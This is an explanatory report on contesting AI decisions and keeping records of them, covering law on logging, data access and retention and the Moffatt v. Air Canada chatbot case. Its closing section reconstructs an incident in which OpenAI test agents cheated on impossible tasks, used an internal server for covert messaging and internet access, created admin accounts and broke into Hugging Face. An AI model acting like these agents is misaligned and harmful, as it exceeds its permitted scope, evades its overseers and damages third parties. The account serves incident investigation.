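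Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not verify the risk score that a court had used in sentencing him or compare his treatment with that of similar defendants. The state's supreme court upheld the use of the score in 2016.

To show age discrimination, a log of 100,000 outcomes that records little more than the applicants' ages could be more useful than one perfect transcript. The sample still has to be large enough, and the analysis has to account for innocent explanations. Stewart reports that a discrimination claim against the retailer Macy's failed because the sample was too small, and that another, about LinkedIn's salary estimates, failed because the company had a legitimate explanation for the difference.

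Stewart also proposes a way for a person to gather evidence of bias without other people's files. After a refusal, she could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the same version of the system and compare the results. In his invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

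Nobody has tried this as a legal right. Generative systems would complicate it because their answers can change by chance, so she would have to submit each version several times and would quickly use up the 50 attempts. A dishonest company could also make its system behave better in tests than in real decisions. Even a clear result would concern only her own application, and a regulator would still need many people's outcomes to find out whom the system had harmed.

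### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

An unauthorised promise is the simplest ground to prove, because the customer has already seen the evidence. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim about such a promise in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel.

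Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused a refund.

The tribunal saw the conversation in that screenshot. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. It supplied a screenshot of part of the web page, but not the section of its tariff (its contract terms) that it wanted to rely on, or any evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been.

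Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, including a chatbot, told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

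The airline did not provide the tariff, so it had not proved any defence under the contract. It also hadn't shown the correct fare, though it was best placed to do so. Rivers therefore inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way. He awarded $812.02 in Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

The published decision includes the working, so anyone can check it. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36. He also put the reduced cost of the outbound flight at $474.23, although the amounts he listed for it ($380, $62.12 and $22.11) add up to $464.23. Each error reduced the damages by $10, so Moffatt should have been awarded $670.88, not $650.88. A person made these errors, but a reader can find them as they could the payslip error, by checking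 the working.

The case is an uncertain precedent for generative AI because, as the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution*, the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. That made no difference to Moffatt, who had to prove what the chatbot said but not why it said it. A customer without a screenshot would have had to get the conversation from the airline, so it is sensible to save a copy before closing the chat window.

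### How people respond to a right of appeal

Several experiments have measured what people think of a right to contest AI decisions. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a story in which a bank refused Kim a loan. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. They also varied Kim's right to contest the decision. Some participants read that Kim had no such right, others that the same system would reconsider the case with new information, and others that a different human would decide afresh. Each participant read one of the 24 resulting versions.

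Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and a right to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected how fair they rated the procedure. They also found no clear difference between the two kinds of appeal.

People felt that Kim had more of a voice in the process when there was an appeal, but still not much. On an exploratory question scored from −3 to 3, the average was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when the same system reconsidered and −0.65 when a new human did.

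A much larger experiment found that people care a great deal about human involvement. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems, eight times each. They randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and whether it offered an explanation, a human assessment from the start, a human review after rejection or an independent bias audit.

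| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Human review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of human assessment from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the study by Yurrita and colleagues, a bank employee looked only at uncertain cases, whereas in the study by Wang and colleagues, a human made the final decision. Participants also rated fairness in one study and made choices in the other.

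Wang and colleagues found that people valued an appeal about as much when the system made more mistakes as when it made fewer. They had decided in advance to count a change of less than five percentage points as negligible, and the result also passed a stricter test of three points. They read this as a sign that people value procedure partly for its own sake, since people who valued appeals only as a way to fix mistakes should have wanted them more when mistakes were more common. This reading is reasonable, but participants knew only that a review was available, not how often it succeeded. Anyone who expected appeals to fail had no reason to want one more when errors were common.

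Interviews give some idea of what people would want to do with a record. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking each to imagine being flagged for illegal holiday letting by a system designed for Amsterdam but not yet in use. The interviewees wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the information. They also wanted to know who was responsible for what, and to have support in contesting the decision, including from others in the same position.

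In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors, who help people deal with welfare agencies, to design and evaluate an interface for understanding and contesting a fraud-detection system. The counsellors gave priority to information about the procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be brief and worded with care for clients who might find them upsetting.

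None of these studies measured whether people who receive the record of a run find more mistakes in it or win more of the appeals they deserve to win. Participants in the two experiments read descriptions of a procedure. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested how readers used explanations of refusals, but its readers were language models. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving people real records, some with a planted error such as the × 52, and counting how many find it. For now, the case for showing claimants the record depends on legal disputes and common sense.

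### Who has to find the mistake?

Critics object that contestability leaves the work of finding errors to the people with the least time, money and knowledge to do it. The woman with the payslip has an easy case, but an applicant with three jobs and irregular hours, or one who struggles to read the letter, could suffer the same mistake and never notice. If the council corrects only the decisions that people challenge, its remaining errors will mostly affect people who can't challenge them.

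Decisions can be hard to challenge even when no AI is involved. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding contestability on the margins*, studied how people deal with refusals of housing assistance. According to the project's web page, Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, they worked in the urban Northeast of the United States and in rural South India, and chose cases without algorithms to see what barriers already existed. They found that people faced significant obstacles to using their rights and relied on lawyers and charity workers to get through the process.

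Pi and colleagues found that when organisations denied or played down harm, claimants had to spend considerable effort proving it, which was hardest for those with few resources. The 43 cases they studied came from news reports, academic studies and an incident database, so people who gave up quietly are largely missing.

One answer is to give claimants expert help. An adviser who sees many refusals might notice the second multiplication by 52, which no single claimant could. Karusala told Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, that these advisers should know how the decisions work. The researchers suggest that systems actively put applicants in touch with them.

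AI could provide some of this help where lawyers are too expensive. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes an assistant that would tell claimants about deadlines, the steps in an appeal and the evidence that could strengthen their case. It would have to avoid inventing facts and giving legal advice, though what counts as legal advice is unclear. It would also need safeguards against an agency using it to discourage appeals. That risk seems serious enough that an independent body should run the assistant.

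An ombudsman can take over much of the investigation, but only after someone complains. Group complaints share the work among more people and make it harder for an organisation to settle one case and leave the others unresolved. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) describes individual and collective routes, in and out of court. Resources make a visible difference to obtaining evidence. In Stewart's data, government agencies and public-interest organisations obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases.

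Challenges can take a very long time to change anything. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about Idaho's Medicaid programme, the state claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued that they had been denied a meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement for the formula. Pi and colleagues, who followed the dispute across fourteen years, report that the state had still not fully implemented the replacement when they wrote.

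Another approach is to make the organisation do more of the work. Hirsbrunner and colleagues argue that the operator of an AI system should have to prove that a decision was fair and lawful, so that the person contesting it doesn't have to prove otherwise. Karusala and colleagues want systems to take on more of the work of preventing refusals. The council could have a person recheck a random sample of refusals every week, and automatically hold any refusal where the multiplier doesn't match the pay period on the payslip.

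Automatic review is the best of these answers for errors the council already knows about, because it also reaches people who never complain. It is much less useful for errors nobody has thought to check for. The rule about pay periods would probably not exist until one monthly-paid applicant had obtained her record and pointed out the 52, so the council still needs a procedure that she, or an adviser acting for her, can realistically use.

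## Who can demand the record, and how long must it be kept?

The woman whose rent claim failed can find the wrong multiplier only if the council has kept the record of run 2207 and has to show it to her. No single law guarantees both. AI regulation mostly requires organisations to keep logs, and people's right to see information about themselves comes mostly from data protection law. Courts can order much fuller disclosure, but usually only after someone starts a lawsuit.

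### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union has the most detailed rules on logging, so suppose for now that her council is in an EU country. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists one group of these, including systems that help decide who gets public benefits, jobs, school places or credit. The rent system would belong to this group, but an airline's chatbot would not. Neither would the agent that refused the ceiling claim, because the only kinds of insurance the annex covers are life and health.

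The AI Act's main logging rule requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). Developers must keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (*Article 19*, activeMind.legal). Deployers have the same minimum (*Article 26*, AI Act Service Desk). Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

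The Act is much vaguer about what goes into a log. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that it sets minimum contents only for Annex III systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, the log must be enough to help spot risks and let the developer and deployer monitor the system. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a bare log might meet part of the recording duty and still be useless for human oversight. A council could plausibly log every refusal and notice a sudden rise, but have no entry showing the × 52.

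Technical standards may eventually fill this gap, but Mahale found that the Commission's request for a logging standard simply tells the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. A draft was open for comment until 20 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher keeps up to date, reports that only one of the requested standards had come out by October, and that it dealt with quality management.

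None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the standards were late.

| Provision | What it gives or requires | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Systems can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 19 | Developers keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
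| Article 26(6) | Deployers keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Deployers tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | People can get an explanation from the deployer | 2 August 2026, but its present reach is disputed |

For AI built into regulated products, the postponed rules start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. If a system is intended for public authorities, its developer and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

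### A right to an explanation before a duty to keep logs

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The right should therefore matter most when a human formally makes the decision, because data protection law gives weaker rights then.

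Article 86 is in a chapter that the 2026 amendments did not postpone. Mahale concludes that the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the right will not take effect in practice until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

The text gives some support to the second view. The article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has itself been postponed. The exemption for older systems also covers "this Regulation" as a whole, not just the logging chapter. Read literally, it means that Article 86 does not apply to any Annex III system now in use. But the lawmakers explained the exemption as a way to give developers more time, and they could easily have postponed Article 86 too. A claimant can reasonably rely on Article 86 now, but she should expect the deployer to dispute that it applies.

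If Mahale is right, a council must already explain its decisions, but the Act does not require it to keep the logs behind them. The council could answer that the system compared her annual income with the limit and recommended refusal, and that a caseworker agreed. This answer would be accurate and probably satisfy Article 86, but it would not reveal the mistake. Article 26 does not yet require the council to tell her that it used a high-risk system, so she may not know that she can ask for an explanation.

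Mahale says that for roughly sixteen months nobody has to keep a record that could be used to build an explanation. That is true under the AI Act, but other rules often require a benefits office or a bank to keep a case file. That file might contain the payslip and the letter but not the calculation.

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, is more specific. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a platform that removes someone's post must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means and how to challenge the removal. If Article 86 required as much, the council would have to give the income figure it had used.

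The EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain data, but its remit is mainly limited to AI in very large platforms and search engines, and to systems whose developer also makes the underlying model. Since July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### What people can get under data protection law

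The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to the woman today. Article 15 lets her ask any organisation for a copy of its data about her, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The first copy is normally free and due within a month, though the organisation can take two more months for a complex request. She doesn't have to say why she wants it. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22, 2023), the EU Court of Justice confirmed this for a patient who wanted his dental records to sue the dentist.

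Two other 2023 judgments help show how much of an AI record this covers. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde and CRIF* (C-487/21), the Court held that the copy must reproduce the person's data faithfully and intelligibly, and must include whole documents where the person needs them to exercise their rights. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a customer and former employee of a bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. He was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches recorded in the bank's logs, but generally not to the names of the employees who made them.

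No court has ruled on a record like run 2207, but these judgments suggest the following answers.

| Item in the record | Can she get it with an access request? |
|---|---|
| Text from her payslip | Yes |
| Calculation: 1,900 × 52 = 98,800 | Yes, because the figure describes her income |
| Recommendation and refusal letter | Yes |
| Human approval | Probably the time, but not usually the caseworker's name |
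| Scheme guidance and system instructions | Only if she needs them to understand her own data |
| Model release and settings | Usually not |

The second row is enough to win her appeal. For this kind of error, an ordinary access request is better than a request for an explanation, because it gives her the figures rather than the council's summary of them.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and where an exception allows such a decision, they can usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the protection covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

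The Court has read "solely" fairly broadly. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), it held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew heavily on it. Regulators also say that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from the article. The caseworker's nine-second approval might count as token, but the woman would need the record of that approval to prove it and show that Article 22 applies to her.

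### Explanations and trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

For fully automated decisions, Article 15 also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars debated for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice settled much of that debate in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. She won a ruling that it had to tell her more, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so. She challenged that refusal in a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her.

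The Court held that a person is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed with one fewer recent change of address.

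A company can still claim that the information is a trade secret, but it must then give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that national law may not contain a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In Idaho's Medicaid dispute, the state had treated its budget formula as a trade secret. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* procedure, a judge could at least have read the formula.

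The judgment is harder to apply to generative AI. A credit agency can usually state which facts its formula uses and how much weight each one has. A council that rents access to a language model can't do that, and may have no contractual right to find out. It can describe the instructions, the documents and the checks. It could also change one fact and run the case again, though a single test would prove little. In run 2207, the stored calculation would be easier to provide and more informative.

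### The United Kingdom and California

The woman's real council is British, so she would rely on the UK's version of the GDPR. Its right of access is similar to the EU's, although UK courts do not have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet*, which came after Brexit. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations need to make only a reasonable and proportionate search for the data, which is another reason for her to give the case number and date and to mention the calculation specifically.

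On 5 February 2026, the same Act also replaced the UK's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, except where they use sensitive data such as health information. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply when there was no "meaningful human involvement", so whether they apply here depends on whether the nine-second approval counts as meaningful. If the council refuses access and she takes it to court, the judge can inspect the disputed material before deciding whether she may see it.

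Because the council is a public body, anyone can also request its scheme guidance and system instructions under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The council normally has 20 working days to answer, and can withhold material for reasons such as commercial harm. A claimant who makes both requests could obtain most of the eight rows. The insurer's customer can use only the access request, because freedom of information law doesn't cover private insurers.

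Neither UK law sets a general minimum period for keeping AI logs. In California, regulations in force since 1 October 2025 require employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for at least four years from its creation or from the personnel decision, whichever is later. This includes data the system used or produced, and the rules also cover systems that only help a person decide. Once an employer knows of a discrimination complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

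California's employment rule is better than the EU's on retention, because the records should outlast an applicant's deadline for complaining to the state's Civil Rights Department, which is generally three years. The rule gives her no direct right to see the records, though, so she may need the agency or a lawsuit to get them.

### Getting the record through a lawsuit

Litigants can demand much more than their own personal data. In American federal courts, each side can ask the other for anything relevant to a claim or defence, provided the burden is proportionate. A claimant can request system instructions, model versions, error reports and other customers' results. Either side can also subpoena outside companies, including the deployer's AI supplier, which helps when the evidence is split between companies.

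English courts are more restrictive. In larger civil cases, parties commonly have to disclose documents that help or damage either side, and a judge can order disclosure before a claim starts or from someone outside the case. Most of these rules don't apply to small claims, where the parties usually exchange only the documents they intend to rely on, so a company can withhold an embarrassing transcript unless the judge asks for it. If the woman sought judicial review of the council's refusal, the council would have a stronger duty to be candid with the court about how it made the decision.

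Many continental systems have no equivalent of American discovery. For some harms, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will help. It covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, subject to proportionality and protection for trade secrets. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data, but not a refused benefit. (Courts can also draw conclusions from a failure to produce evidence.)

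### The dispute over ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations, from users who had nothing to do with the case, as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their work and what people used it for. OpenAI normally removed conversations within about 30 days after users deleted them. The publishers argued that this destroyed evidence, because someone who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation.

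On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. It did not cover the company's Enterprise customers or business customers whose agreements said nothing would be stored. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users, and individual users tried to join the case to protect their privacy. Judge Wang denied the users' requests, and in June District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order.

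The order came more than sixteen months into the case and could not recover conversations that OpenAI had already erased. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to preserve conversations, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for conversations from 26 September onwards, but had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue saving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

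The parties next argued over which conversations the publishers could read. The publishers had first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it held. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it contained no conversation begun while the preservation order was in force. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It said more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant ones.

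Judge Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to remove identifying details from all 20 million conversations and produce them, and on 2 December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that even conversations that did not reproduce the publishers' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. She treated users' privacy as one factor in deciding what was proportionate, and considered it adequately protected by the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the material. Judge Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but he found that case different, partly because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to the company.

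The rulings make sense as a way to get evidence about how millions of people use a product, since a search for quotations from *The Times* would have missed much of it. The privacy protection is less reassuring. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Anyone could see the AOL data, while the ChatGPT sample went to a limited group under a court order. But conversations usually contain far more about a person than searches do, and the details of someone's life can still identify them after their name is removed.

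Someone with an individual complaint has good reason to ask early for the records to be preserved. A newspaper with a large legal team took more than a year to obtain a preservation order, and most claimants could not afford to seek one.

### When deletion comes before the claim

Minimum retention periods are often much shorter than the time people have to complain or sue.

| Where | Minimum period for AI records | Time to complain or sue |
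|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Six months, from December 2027 for Annex III systems | Depends on the claim and country. Product liability: three years from when the person should have known, usually with a ten-year limit |
| England | No general minimum | Judicial review: at most three months. Discrimination in services: six months. Breach of contract: six years |
| California, employment | Four years | Discrimination: usually three years to complain to the state agency |

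People in Ireland generally have six years to sue for breach of contract. In an invented case there, a warehouse company uses an AI system, first sold in January 2028, to assess performance and decide who has earned a contractual bonus. The system treats one worker's approved sick leave as unexplained absence.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2028 | The system recommends no bonus, a manager approves, and the company doesn't pay |
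| 31 July 2028 | The six-month minimum ends |
| 1 August 2028 | The company deletes the log under its normal schedule |
| 18 September 2028 | A colleague discovers that the system miscounted his own sick leave |
| 2 October 2028 | The worker asks for her record, and the company replies that it no longer has it |
| 15 January 2029 | She sues, with five years of the limitation period left |

The company has followed the retention rule, provided that six months was "appropriate to the intended purpose" and no other law required a longer period. She might argue that records from a system that decides pay should be kept longer, since disputes about pay often start late. If she loses that argument, her claim isn't hopeless, because she still has her contract and her sick notes, but she can no longer show what the system did with them.

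The technical description of the system would still exist. Mahale points out that developers must keep it for ten years, while the minimum for logs is six months. The description could show her how the system was supposed to treat sick leave, but not how it treated hers.

### The case for deleting records

Organisations have good reasons not to keep everything for six years, even though that is the obvious remedy. The GDPR requires them to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The possibility of a lawsuit can justify keeping some records, but not storing every payslip and conversation indefinitely. Storing them all would also expose most people in the records to risk for the benefit of the few who complain.

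The more records a company stores, and the longer it keeps them, the more a leak can expose. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys.

Detailed records also allow surveillance. An entry showing that caseworker 18 spent nine seconds on a refusal can help a claimant, but a year of such entries would let a manager rank caseworkers by speed, which might push them to approve recommendations even faster. People who use a chatbot for help with debt, illness or immigration have reason to fear that their words may later reach an employer, the police or an opponent in a lawsuit, and some will stop asking for help.

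A sensible compromise would be to keep different parts of the record for different periods. For each refusal under the rent scheme, the council could keep the extracted payslip text, the calculation, the rule, the output, the versions and the approval until the main deadlines have passed. It could delete the scanned images and any irrelevant personal details sooner. It would need much less for approved claims, but it shouldn't delete everything, because a claimant who alleges discrimination has to compare refusals with approvals. A few relevant facts and the outcome, without names, would often be enough. Even so, the council will sometimes delete a detail that turns out to matter.

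Storing records separately reduces the harm from keeping more of them. The council could move older records out of the system that caseworkers use, keep names and case numbers in another database, and log every attempt to link them back to the records. Judge Wang's order to "segregate" the ChatGPT data followed the same idea. Separate storage protects people from casual browsing and some leaks, but not from a court order for the contents.

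The third measure is a hold, which stops deletion when someone complains. Data protection law already supports this. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person can ask an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim, and the right to erasure has an exception for legal claims. A hold should cover the complainant's file, the system's configuration and comparable cases. Otherwise, the organisation may delete evidence that a refusal was part of a pattern.

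Holds are the best value of these measures because they keep detailed records only for disputes that arise. They fail when the person learns of the problem too late, as the warehouse worker did. A six-month default is too short for decisions about pay, benefits or credit, where mistakes often come to light slowly. Organisations could make holds much more useful at almost no cost by stating on every refusal letter when they will delete the record and how to stop the deletion.

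## How do investigators reconstruct an incident from logged runs?

An incident investigation also starts by stopping the deletion of records. Suppose the council investigates release 4.1's errors with monthly pay. It puts a hold on the rent scheme's records and sets the period to examine, from the release's first day in use to the day someone withdrew it. It searches for every refusal based on a monthly payslip, puts the entries of each run in order and checks which program or person produced each one. To test the suspected cause, it re-runs some of the claims with the pay period in a separate box. In its report, the council lists what it couldn't settle, such as the claims whose payslip text is missing.

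Larger investigations have the same stages: preserve the evidence, bound the period, find the relevant runs, order the events, link actions to agents, test causes and state what remains uncertain. Investigators rarely complete them in one pass, because a late discovery often shows that they chose the wrong period or runs. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, is a good example. Both companies and an outside team reconstructed parts of it and published their findings.

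### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI system can attack a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the agents in isolated environments and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They used an internal server that supplied software packages both as a message board and as a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, using credentials they had found online and flaws they had found in its software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model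 and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The agents had been instructed to attack only the program named in their task.

### Two records of one attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its systems, and said it did not know which model the agents used. The company had its own server logs. While stopping the attack, its staff also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computing environment that the agents had taken over and used as a base.

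The company matched the two sets of logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into some 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the technical timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* were uneven, with 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July.

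These details revealed little about who was responsible. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* points out that even the 27 July timeline, published after OpenAI had admitted its part, describes a single agent from a single run. METR later counted about 700 agents in the attack. Hugging Face's mistake is understandable because so much of the activity passed through the same outside base.

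OpenAI, by contrast, held the transcripts of the runs but did not know that the runs had reached Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about its package server led its responders to the ExploitGym runs, but they had not yet found evidence linking the runs to Hugging Face.

The connection between the two companies' investigations emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and it replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was when OpenAI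 realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Two more matches supported this conclusion.

| Shared item | In OpenAI's evidence | In Hugging Face's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Among the files from the storage account | Two already replaced during the response to the attack |
| Server name | OpenAI's own package server | Appeared in the investigation |
| Storage account | The agents' staging area for files and stolen data | The same account appeared in the investigation |

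The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because two thieves can get the same password. The server name was much stronger evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use a server inside OpenAI. These two details and the storage account together made coincidence very unlikely.

No run number covered both companies' systems, so investigators had to link the two through things the agents had carried from one to the other. The link also depended on OpenAI asking about the credentials and on Hugging Face having kept a list of those it had replaced.

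### Preserving evidence during an attack

The storage account's files made the connection possible only because OpenAI had preserved them before removing them from public view. Responders can easily remove evidence before preserving it, because their first duty is to stop the damage. That usually means deleting accounts, wiping machines and shutting down programs, all of which can destroy evidence.

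OpenAI had dealt with an earlier problem on the same server at the start of July. It took the server offline on 5 July and says it preserved the storage. The replacement started empty, so the agents' earlier messages were no longer on the live system. METR's team later saw only one transcript from before the change. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. A copy of the message board made the same day became one of METR's two main sources.

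OpenAI also shut down the research model and put its files in encrypted storage. This kept the model from doing more harm and preserved it as evidence, but METR could not work with the model itself. Ezell and colleagues want investigators of severe incidents to be able to do so. OpenAI told METR that the model was unavailable even to OpenAI's own researchers.

Copying logs automatically to a separate system is the best way to protect them, because responders in the middle of an attack have no time to decide which records an investigator might want later.

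### The earlier warnings

The choice of starting date changes what kind of incident this appears to be.

| Possible start | What happened that day |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents wrote their first file to the package server |
| 12 May | An agent left the first message there, asking others for a missing file |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to the server |
| 7 July | The first of the ExploitGym runs that METR studied began |
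| 9 July | The first action that Hugging Face recovered took place |

Starting the account on 9 July makes the incident look like a sudden attack and leaves out the habit that developed over almost three months from April, during which OpenAI had several chances to notice it. METR examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI had chosen, and nearly all of its transcripts date from 7 July onwards. The end date is just as debatable, because agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

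OpenAI's staff had seen some of the early signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also observed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

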